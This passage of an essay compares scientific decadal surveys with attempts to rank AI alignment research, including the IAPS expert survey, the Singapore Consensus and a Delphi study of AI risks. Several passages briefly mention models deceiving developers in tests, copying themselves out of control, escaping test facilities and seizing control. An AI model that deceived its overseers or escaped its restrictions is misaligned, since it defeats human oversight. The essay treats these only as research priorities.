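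| Facility | Value for the eight questions | First cut recommended | The NSF's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ships | Needed for essentially all of them | 5% | Agreed, with help from a smaller fleet and cheaper fuel |
| Scientific ocean drilling | Critical or important for more than half | 10% | Agreed, but said that large savings depended on foreign partners paying more |
| Ocean Observatories Initiative, a network of moored and cabled instruments | Fewer strong matches | 20% | Agreed, but waited until the operating agreement expired in 2017 |

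The committee also advised the NSF to plan on building no more than two of the three new regional ships it was considering. But it warned against making ordinary research grants conform to the eight questions. Grant programmes needed to be free to support promising new ideas and respond to unexpected events, and research on sea level and ocean acidification had advanced in the previous decade even though earlier reports had not highlighted those topics.

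In its reply, the NSF (2015) accepted most of the recommendations on facilities and said it would use the savings for research and technology. It called the eight questions helpful for assessing a broad portfolio, but said it would continue to fund excellent work "regardless of the specific research topic". The questions therefore had little influence on individual grants, which was roughly what the committee had wanted. The NSF mainly used them as a scientific reason for cutting one facility more than another.

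The NSF acted on the advice. In 2017 it ordered the removal of two groups of moorings in the far south, one in the Pacific and one in the Atlantic, and cited the survey in its announcement (NSF 2017). The next ocean survey, the National Academies' *Forecasting the Ocean* (2025), found that the agency had reached the even split between facilities and research and roughly kept to it, although an ageing fleet had recently pushed costs up again. This is a better record than most astronomy surveys have, perhaps because moving money within an existing budget is easier than finding billions of dollars for a new observatory.

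The observatory network was also easier to scale back than the drilling programme. The committee noted that the network consisted of separate parts, so the NSF could drop some and keep the rest. The drilling programme relied on one ship, the *JOIDES Resolution*. The NSF could trim the ship's running costs, but in 2024 it announced that it was ending the agreement to operate it. That left American scientists unable to collect cores from most of the world's seabed, although the 2015 committee had considered drilling critical for three of its eight questions.

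The 2025 committee was even less inclined to rank small projects. The NSF asked it to highlight a few priorities for additional investment, on the understanding that the agency would keep funding basic research across ocean science. The National Academies chose three broad themes (the ocean and climate, ecosystem resilience, and extreme events) and separately recommended continued support for a broad range of basic research.

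Ocean science supports the argument that committees should leave small grants alone, but it also shows that a survey can be useful in a field funded largely through such grants. The 2015 committee gave its sponsor a defensible ratio between two kinds of spending. Alignment funders might want similar advice on how much to spend on shared computing, researcher training and grants, or how much to reserve for ideas outside the established agendas.

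### Social science and particle physics

A field with almost no expensive shared equipment is a harder test. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked the Academies to help develop a ten-year agenda for social and behavioural research that could support intelligence analysts, according to the charge quoted in *Are Our Intelligence Agencies Getting The Wrong Advice?* (2019), a blog post about the resulting survey. The organisers set up a website called IdeaBuzz where social scientists could propose and discuss research that might improve analysis within ten years, according to COSSA's *Academies Decadal Survey Seeking Social Science Research Ideas to Improve Intelligence Analysis*. (COSSA is an association that lobbies for social science.)

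The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) gave the intelligence agencies an agenda to develop rather than a ranked list of projects to fund. According to Templin's *New decadal survey for the social and behavioral sciences presents guidance* (2019), its leading recommendation was that the agencies should make sustained collaboration with social scientists a key priority when setting their research objectives.

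There is little public evidence of what the agencies did in response. Federal representatives attended an event in September 2019 to discuss the findings and next steps, according to COSSA's *National Academies Hosts Official Launch of Decadal Survey* (2019). Some of the follow-up may be secret. But a recommendation to collaborate is also hard to check, because an agency can claim to have followed it after holding a few meetings. An alignment survey could easily end the same way. If a committee ranked nothing and told funders to support a healthy range of work, most funders would agree and carry on as before.

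Particle physicists, who depend on accelerators and huge detectors, have the opposite problem. They divide the work of a decadal survey between two groups. First, members of the American Physical Society organise a study called Snowmass, in which physicists write white papers and hold meetings on what each part of the field could achieve, but don't rank the projects. The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5) then ranks them and advises the Department of Energy and the NSF. Its recommendations must fit budget scenarios that the agencies supply.

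P5's December 2023 report ranked five major new projects. CMB-S4, the background-radiation project, came first, but it lost its federal support in 2025 despite also having Astro2020's backing. For small experiments, P5 recommended that the Department of Energy hold regular competitions. Particle physicists are about as used to ranking projects as any scientists, and they also left the small ones to peer review.

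Snowmass may be more useful to alignment researchers than P5. It lets a field describe its options in detail, including their costs and possible discoveries, before any are rejected. Arb's review does a little of this already, but Arb's reviewers are outsiders to most of the agendas and had two hours for each. Researchers who wrote their own entries and then answered critics from other agendas would give funders much better material. Funders could use it even if no panel ever ranked the agendas.

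### What alignment researchers might need to share

The best objection to all this is that some alignment research depends on large computing clusters, access to the most capable models or secure places to test them, which no ordinary grant can buy. A committee could compare these resources much as oceanographers compared their ships.

Computing is the least like a telescope, because researchers can rent it by the hour. AISI's alignment fund gives some grantees Amazon Web Services credits as well as money. A supercomputer that a government buys outright is closer to a facility. Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, cost the British government £225 million, more than eight times as much as AISI's fund, but it serves AI research of all kinds. An alignment committee could reasonably ask for a share of its time, but would need very good evidence to request another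 supercomputer.

The National Deep Inference Fabric is a cheaper example and closer to what alignment researchers need. The NSF awarded $9 million for it in 2024. The project, led by Northeastern University, lets researchers inspect and alter the computations inside large open models without owning the hardware to run them. Interpretability researchers can share it roughly as astronomers share an observatory.

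Money can't necessarily buy access to the most capable models, because the companies that own them decide who may study them and how closely. A company might let outsiders send a model questions but not retrain it or inspect its internal workings. A committee could still say which kinds of access would help the most research agendas. Reverse engineering a model requires access to its internals, while much of the research on debate needs only a model that answers questions. AI companies might be harder to persuade than the military was over adaptive optics, since they would be revealing commercial secrets to outsiders who might publish embarrassing results.

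Of the projects an alignment survey might rank, a secure evaluation facility is the most like a telescope. Researchers who want to know whether a model would try to escape its restrictions need somewhere that it can't escape from and where nobody can steal it. A partly built facility would be useless, or even harmful, because people might trust it. Several teams could share one, and the security would have to be in place before the first experiment. An independent cost estimate would also work fairly well. Engineers have built secure data centres before, so a contractor could price the facility from experience once the committee had decided which attackers it had to keep out.

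A survey organised by research agenda might miss these needs altogether. Arb Research's review, the field's most detailed inventory, deliberately excludes security, including data centres built to a high security standard. These are not research agendas, so the exclusion is reasonable, but it removes some of the items that would be easiest to rank. Most of the available prices are also for general-purpose machines, so a committee would have to commission its own designs and estimates before it could compare an evaluation facility with, say, a larger pool of computing time.

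An alignment survey could then use the ocean committee's method and mark each proposed facility as critical, useful or irrelevant to each agenda. This would take much less agreement than ranking the agendas, because someone who considers interpretability hopeless can still accept that interpretability researchers need access to a model's internals. The method favors facilities that serve many agendas, even if most of those agendas are unpromising. It would also do little for theorists, such as the three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda, who need salaries far more than a supercomputer.

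Ocean scientists' experience also suggests consulting users early. William Boicourt, who chaired the observatory network's advisory committee, told Eos that engaging the scientific community had been "an insufficient priority" while engineers were building the network. The survey committee heard little broad support for the network, which would cost at least $55 million a year to run. Planners of an alignment cluster could avoid this problem by asking researchers which experiments they would run on it and which of them would give up grant money to pay for it.

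Running costs are the larger danger. The NSF started several of its ocean facilities when it expected its budget to grow, and when the growth stopped, running them left less money for grants. Alignment funders could quickly repeat the mistake, because computing hardware needs ongoing spending on electricity and staff and becomes obsolete within a few years. The ocean committee proposed holding major facilities to 40 to 50 per cent of the division's budget while budgets stayed flat. The right figure for alignment is probably much lower, since so many of the field's projects still consist of a few people with an idea, but funders should agree on a limit before they build anything.

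## Has anyone ranked alignment research, or proposed to?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ranked alignment research on a small scale in 2025. It published scores for 76 areas of AI safety and security research, based on ratings from 53 experts. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a decadal survey of alignment research.

Two other efforts come fairly close to a ranking. Participants at two conferences in Singapore agreed on lists of research priorities but did not rank them. In the other effort, 272 experts rated the risks from AI, but not the research that might reduce them. Funders' lists are less useful as rankings, since AISI tells applicants that a detailed entry in its agenda doesn't mean the area is more important.

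### The 2025 expert survey

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI reliability and security is held back by a lack of money, skilled people, and knowledge of which directions would reduce the most risk for a given effort. The survey was designed to help with the third. IAPS describes it as the first study to quantify expert priorities across the whole field, which is probably right, because the earlier surveys the paper cites covered governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety.

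The starting list had 105 research areas in 20 categories. Most came from a published overview of open problems with large language models, and about 15 experts then suggested additions, deletions and changes. The list includes only technical work on a model or its immediate surroundings, so it leaves out policy. It is still much broader than alignment, because it includes data-centre security, privacy and fairness as well as debate, control and interpretability.

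IAPS invited 515 researchers, beginning with the first author of each paper it had picked to illustrate an area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about one in ten. Each chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them. The survey produced 546 assessments, or roughly ten per respondent and five per area.

For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

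- **Importance.** Resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability.** An additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" in addressing the area's underlying challenges.

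An area's promise score is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, with a maximum of 25. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. These were the top five of the remaining 76.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling: forecasting which new capabilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
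| 2 | Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade people or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for tracking what agents built on language models do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

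The experts preferred measuring dangers to working on their causes. O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 areas as involving evaluation, detection or monitoring. Mathematical theory scored poorly, and the study of how training algorithms find their solutions came last, with a score of 4.67.

The main alignment agendas are scattered through the list. Control mechanisms for untrusted models came 15th with a score of 17.00. Debate came 32nd with 14.35, because its raters thought it important (4.10) but were less sure that $10 million would help (3.50). Within interpretability, checking whether its methods work came 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which is close to what Arb Research calls reverse engineering, came 60th.

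A funder could reasonably use these results in opposite ways. A funder that trusts the field's judgment would put more money into evaluations. AISI, which has said it looks for areas the field underrates, might see debate's modest score as a reason to keep funding debate.

### Three ratings at the top

The order depends on very few people. All three experts who rated the importance of the top area gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83, and it would have ranked third. If the same expert had given it 3, it would have ranked sixth. CBRN evaluations, which ranked second, would have dropped to fifth if one expert had rated their importance a point lower.

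The sixth area on the list, detecting capabilities that earlier tests have missed, had 16 raters. If one of them had rated its importance a point higher or lower, its score would have changed by only 0.27. But most areas had far fewer raters, and 29 of the 76 had only three or four importance ratings.

The results for different areas are also not fully independent, because respondents chose whole categories to rate. Evaluations of CBRN risks, deception and cyber capabilities all belong to one category, so as few as four people could have put all three in the top five. If those four rated generously, the whole category would have risen. An astronomy survey committee avoids this problem because the same 20 people compare everything on the final list.

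Most respondents were also probably rating their own field. IAPS recruited people who had published in these areas and asked them to stick to what they knew, which is sensible for technical questions. But rating one's own field is the conflict of interest that Astro2010 screened for, even when that meant losing knowledgeable people. The alignment survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check how much respondents favoured their own work.

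This makes one of their more hopeful findings hard to interpret. They report that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability, and they take this as a strong sign that good opportunities exist. It could equally mean that researchers think their own subject deserves more money.

Respondents also didn't have to choose between areas. They could rate every area 5, and only eight of the 76 areas averaged below the neutral mark of 3 for importance. O'Brien and colleagues based their method partly on *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Experts in that survey considered 50 safety practices for AI companies, and a majority agreed with 98 per cent of them. Experts tend to approve of everything when they are allowed to, whereas Bahcall's committee had to reject most of what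 it studied.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call the results directional and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. The survey gives some reason to think that evaluations and the monitoring of agents deserve more money, but a funder shouldn't prefer the area ranked first to the one ranked fifth because of their scores.

### What the promise score leaves out

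More respondents would make the averages steadier, but they wouldn't solve some problems with the questions themselves.

The importance scale stops at 5, so an expert who strongly agrees that an area would significantly reduce severe harm can't give a higher score to one that would reduce it ten times as much. The threshold of 100 deaths makes this worse, because research that might prevent an industrial accident can get the same score as research that might prevent human extinction, the risk that led many alignment researchers to enter the field.

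The two questions also concern different amounts of progress. Importance is about the effect of solving the whole problem, while tractability is about whether $10 million would produce a measurable advance. An area can therefore score well on both even if $10 million would leave the problem almost entirely unsolved. This may partly explain why evaluations did so well, since a team can usually show within two years that it has built a better test.

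But the tractability question has one advantage over an ordinary ranking: it specifies an *additional* $10 million, so a careful respondent would give a lower rating to an area that already had plenty of funding. That is close to what a funder dividing a budget needs to know, although the funder would also want ratings for the $10 million after that.

Cut-offs affected the published list too. O'Brien and colleagues say that their 15 most promising areas all averaged at least 4 on both questions, but safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning (3.50) averaged below 4 on tractability. Applying the rule as stated would have replaced them with communication protocols and pluralistic value alignment, which concerns AI systems that serve people with different values.

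A funder also can't infer anything about the priority of the 29 unscored areas from their absence. They include everything in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, for which too few experts responded. They also include evaluations of how well AI systems can automate AI research, which received two or fewer ratings on at least one question in early 2025. But the 2026 Singapore report lists ways of measuring such automation among its priorities.

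### Important areas that $10 million might not fix

O'Brien and colleagues separately list areas that experts considered important but harder to advance with $10 million in two years. The summary mentions eight, but the results table has nine.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 |
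| Mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
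| Eliciting latent knowledge: getting a model to report what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification: using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 0.78 |

Six of the nine areas concern security, and the rest concern understanding or supervising models. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes, and suggest that governments pay for some of them. The survey therefore gives some support to having a committee compare big shared resources, such as a secure evaluation facility, separately from small grants.

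However, IAPS asked about only one sum of money. An expert might have given a low tractability rating because the work would cost $100 million, or because no amount of outside money would help. A funder would need to know which before launching a bigger programme. Access control had the largest gap, and much of that work happens inside companies that decide how to protect their own systems.

"Not tractable" is also too strong for most of the list. Only access control and preventing self-copying averaged below 3. The area on models' reasoning averaged 3.50, halfway between neutral and agreement, and is also among the 15 most promising areas.

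### Where the experts agreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured agreement by averaging the variances of the importance and tractability ratings. A variance of zero means everyone gave the same answer, and an even spread across all five answers would give a variance of about 2.

| Strongest agreement | Variance | Strongest disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 0.29 | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.80 |
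| Multi-agent security | 0.34 | Feature and circuit analysis | 2.56 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | Data-centre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 0.47 | Evidence of, and protection against, hardware tampering | 1.95 |

The five areas of strongest agreement are all among the 15 most promising, partly because ratings that average well above 4 on a scale with a maximum of 5 usually can't be very spread out. Still, 16 people rated the first area and 14 or 15 rated evaluation methodology, so these are the survey's most reliable results. A funder who wanted to act on the survey might start with these two areas, even though neither is among the five most promising.

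The disagreements may be more informative than the ranks. Verifiable architectures, which would let engineers prove that an AI system behaves safely, came 45th with an average importance of 3.92. The variance was so high that this mildly favorable average must combine ratings from keen supporters with ratings from a few people who thought the work nearly worthless. Dropping the area because it came 45th would mean ignoring the supporters without hearing their argument, whereas a survey committee would have asked both sides to explain their views.

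Disagreement can depend on the wording. The interpretability researchers who responded, for example, mostly agreed that the field should test whether its methods work, but disagreed sharply about mapping a model's circuits. Testing the methods first might also show which group is right about the circuits.

### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers at the Singapore conferences tried to agree on a document instead of filling in a questionnaire. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a consultation draft by an eight-person planning committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Xue Lan. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs, and on research lists from AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft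 on 26 April 2025. Writers revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments, and published the result on 8 May.

They sorted technical research into three groups, excluding policy:

- **Risk assessment.** How can developers and outsiders measure how likely and how severe a harm is?
- **Development.** How can engineers specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification?
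- **Control.** How can people monitor a system once it is in use, and intervene when it goes wrong?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a second meeting in May 2026 and adds a group on society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing, and a 14-member steering committee and all the participants commented on drafts. The contributors came from 13 countries and included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and several governments' AI safety institutes, all in a personal capacity.

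The 2026 writers call a subject a "priority" if it deserves more research now. They describe three priorities as critical after the events of the previous year: preventing and withstanding misuse, making models safe when anyone can download them, and evaluating and controlling AI systems that can undermine human oversight. A guide for policymakers then lists roughly 35 research directions in seven areas, from cyberattacks to mental health. It also lists five needs that cut across the areas, such as secure places for outsiders to test models.

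The area closest to alignment is loss of control. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check that an AI system supervising other AI systems is trustworthy. Another priority is keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable so that people can monitor it.

These priorities are sensible, but they are unranked and have no cost estimates. O'Brien and colleagues likewise class the 2025 edition as an overview that describes the field without ranking it. A philanthropy with £10 million could use either edition to check that a proposal addressed a recognised problem, but not to choose between two proposals that both did.

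The 2026 guide does sometimes say what kind of help an area needs, which is more useful to a funder. For example, it says that the science on child safety and image-based abuse is fairly mature, and that the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. A grant to help companies adopt existing tools might therefore achieve more than a grant to invent new ones. For downloadable models, the guide describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

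The Singapore Consensus represents a weaker form of agreement than the one reached at Irvine, where every member of Bahcall's committee had to accept a ranking in which some projects lost. It describes rounds of comment but no vote, and participants could support one priority without giving up another. That kind of agreement is much easier to reach, and it may be the most one can expect from more than 100 people who met for a day or two.

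The achievement is mainly diplomatic. Researchers from rival companies and countries contributed to a single document. It identifies research that competitors could safely share, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. Such cooperation would be valuable, but the research rivals are willing to share isn't necessarily the research that would reduce the most risk.

### Ranking risks instead of research

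In the largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and gave them a list of 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again.

In September 2025 the experts first rated the risks, with optional written explanations. In October they saw the distribution of ratings and the anonymized explanations, and could revise their own ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, far more than any area in the IAPS survey.

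For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Experts made these estimates twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

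| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

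The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. With practical efforts, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn that these estimates are beliefs, not measured frequencies. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

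Even with this many raters, the order isn't very firm. Three risks tie for first place, and only 0.05 points separate them from the fifth. A different measure would also change the list. Misalignment, the risk that alignment research directly addresses, isn't among the five most severe, but experts gave it roughly a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, well above the figure for false information. When all the experts chose their three biggest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27 per cent of the lists.

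Even a perfect ranking of risks by size wouldn't tell a funder which research to pay for, because the value of research also depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose one danger has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and £10 million of research would cut that chance by a hundredth, to 19.8 per cent. Another has a 10 per cent chance, and the same money would cut it by a tenth, to 9 per cent. Research on the smaller risk would then reduce the chance of catastrophe five times as much for the same money.

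Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk was. Differences between their two scenarios may not show tractability either. The estimated chance of catastrophe from racing fell from 17 to 7 per cent when experts assumed practical efforts, but Saeri and colleagues explain that larger falls might also mean that efforts were already under way or that a bigger risk had further to fall. The experts may also have been imagining different policies.

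Risks and research agendas also don't match one to one. Better evaluations might help with weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment all at once, so a funder who considered each risk separately could undervalue them each time. Racing and the centralisation of power, on the other hand, are mostly problems for governments. Saeri and colleagues point to competition policy and labour protections as remedies for concentrated power, and alignment grants can't provide either.

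A ranking of risks is more useful for choosing a programme's topic. A government that accepted these results might spend more on biosecurity or on preventing races between developers, and then ask specialists which research would help. Astro2010 divided the work between its science and programme panels in much the same way.

### The three methods beside a decadal survey

All three methods lack something that astronomers rely on.

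| | How experts deliberate | Costs | What they put in order | A funder committed to using the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decadal survey | Panels and a committee meet over 18 to 24 months | Independent estimates for the largest projects | Projects, within classes of cost | Agencies that sponsor the survey and usually adopt its priorities |
| 2025 expert survey | Respondents answer once, alone | The same $10 million for every area | 76 research areas | None |
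| Singapore Consensus | Participants meet briefly and comment on drafts | None | Nothing | None |
| 2026 Delphi study | Anonymous experts revise their ratings over three rounds | None | 24 risks | None |

The expert survey is the only one of the three that ranks research, but its respondents deliberated least. Those who rated an area 5 didn't have to defend that rating to those who rated it 2. Experts in the Delphi study could at least read the opposing argument. The study's three rounds resemble the three straw ballots that Bahcall's committee held before its final meeting, but unlike the Delphi experts, the committee then had to agree on one list. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi method exposes some disagreements without resolving them.

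Missing cost estimates matter less for small grants, where the funder can see the price in each application, than for large projects. The expert survey points towards expensive security programmes, though nobody has estimated their cost. The Webb telescope is a warning against ranking large projects without a reliable price.

The lack of a committed funder also affects how people answer. Astronomers take a decadal survey seriously because they expect NASA and the NSF to act on it. The 53 respondents to the IAPS survey had no such expectation. The organisers told them that their answers would help inform funders' priorities in general, which may partly explain why nine in ten invitees didn't reply.

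An alignment survey could build on the work of a National Academies committee on a related subject. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded the committee's report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The committee, chaired by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, had to identify gaps between machine learning and safety engineering and set a research agenda for closing them. The report covers physical systems in fields such as transport and leaves out security, so it isn't an alignment survey. But it shows that a philanthropy can pay the Academies for a research agenda on AI, and that experts from universities and companies will serve on the committee. The Academies have also been preparing a shorter paper on security, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*.

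A cheaper experiment would be to combine the two questionnaires. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and tractable ways of reducing risk are, and the IAPS list of research areas would be a reasonable starting point. Experts could rate each area, read the best arguments on both sides, then rate it again and say how much money it needs. The first Delphi study took about three months from the first round to the last, so a second could show fairly quickly whether experts disagree about verifiable architectures or circuit analysis only because they haven't heard each other's reasons.

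## Can researchers who disagree about the problem produce a useful ranking?

Researchers who disagree about what the danger is can probably still produce a useful ranking. But a funder should usually back the best work under each of the main views, rather than average the views into one list and pay only for whatever comes first.

Like astronomers, alignment researchers argue about which project would best serve a goal they share. They also disagree about how hard alignment is and what a failure would look like. Some think certain safety research does harm because it lets companies deploy dangerous systems sooner.

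### Agreeing on the goal but not the method

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Evan Hubinger, who now leads a team at Anthropic, thought interpretability was essential because nothing else could rule out that a model was deceiving people. Ajeya Cotra wanted more effort put into black-box evaluations, which test how a model behaves without looking inside it. She thought evaluations might get researchers 85 per cent of the way, and doubted there was time for the breakthroughs interpretability needed.

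Both sides wanted to detect dangerous models, but they disagreed about the odds of success and the time available. Astronomers have similar disagreements when they compare a proven instrument with a more ambitious one. A survey committee can make progress on such disagreements by asking each side for evidence and cost estimates.

Some of these disagreements are also smaller than they look. Hubinger supports a plan in which developers build an AI system that can do alignment research and then have it work on the hardest problems. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that an "AI scientist" won't solve alignment in this way. But it also says AI should take a growing part in safety research, and Hubinger thinks people must keep working on the hard problems themselves, partly because developers in a race may not leave the AI enough time. A funder might make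 many of the same grants under either position.

### How hard is alignment, and what would failure look like?

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah. The scale runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but thinks the whole task could still turn out to be as hard as Apollo.

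Hubinger argues that people can still read a record of what a model did, recognise misbehaviour and correct it, but that developers lose this check once a model's work is too complex for anyone to judge. He accepts that models have already deceived their developers in tests, but says those cases were easy to spot because the models wrote down their reasons or hid them badly.

He is most worried about training models by trial and error on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because such training rewards gathering resources and power. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 20 to 25 per cent. In November 2025 he still considered it the biggest threat, and thought developers had done little of it. He has become less worried about misalignment from a model's initial training on text, and has cut his estimate for that from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

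Adrià Garriga-Alonso disagrees, and quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that developers are basically succeeding in making models that try to do what people intend. He thinks developers can survive many failures and learn from each one. Because new models are expensive and improve gradually, he doesn't expect any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

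Other researchers fall between them. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* the same month that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But he told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes.

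Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso largely agree about current models but disagree about whether the lessons from them will carry over to models whose work people can't check. Another good result on a current model will encourage Garriga-Alonso without surprising Hubinger, so a survey committee couldn't settle the question by waiting a year for more such results.

Researchers also worry about different failures. Seven of McLean's 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent. She worried more that AI would make extreme inequality permanent, and wanted more open-source models to prevent this. Another interviewee considered the misuse of open-source models an existential threat. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems would ignore society's rules and destroy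 trust in institutions such as banks, so she was studying whether AI agents can learn those rules. An agenda that one of these people ranked first might seem irrelevant to another, even if they agreed on every experimental result.

### Research that might do harm

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai argued that work on some safety problems may be worse than useless. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and politicians can recognize and understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while such a problem remains open, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves researchers less time for problems that the leaders never noticed. Dai concludes that researchers should work on the obscure problems, above all by making them easier to understand.

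The argument has odd consequences. Dai says he felt inexplicably bad when he heard that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field. He later decided he had really wanted them to work on the obscure problems.

One of Dai's readers reasonably doubted that visible problems stop anybody, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. This suggests that Dai can't assume a visible problem will delay a release, though one contract doesn't show that it never does. Dai also mentions a reply from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve the obvious problems of current models before they can tackle the obscure ones.

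Most alignment researchers seem to reject a strict rule against alignment work that might make AI more capable. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that about 125 alignment researchers generally disagreed that people should avoid such work. The respondents had wrongly expected their colleagues to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible. But a researcher could accept the risk of advancing capabilities and still share Dai's concern about removing obstacles to deployment.

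Dividing the money doesn't settle this dispute. A researcher who considers research on debate useless can tolerate funding for it, but one who thinks it will hasten a catastrophe is unlikely to accept a package that includes it, even if the package also funds their own agenda.

### What surveys of opinion have found

In 2020, Andrew Critch published one of the earlier attempts to score research areas. He gave each of ten areas a score out of 10 for how much it would help prevent an existential catastrophe. Interpretability and accountability both got 8. Preference learning, in which a system works out what people want, got 1. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions also got 1, partly because Critch thought companies would mostly use it to deploy AI faster.

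Critch's ratings reflect an unusual view of the problem. Most alignment research tries to make one AI system serve one person or institution, which he thought was inadequate for a world where many people and many systems interact. He therefore valued research that would show governments what they could realistically demand of AI companies. He gave fairness a 6, but too few specialists replied for the 2025 expert survey to score either fairness or accountability. A survey's scope and choice of respondents can affect the final list more than a point or two on anyone's ratings.

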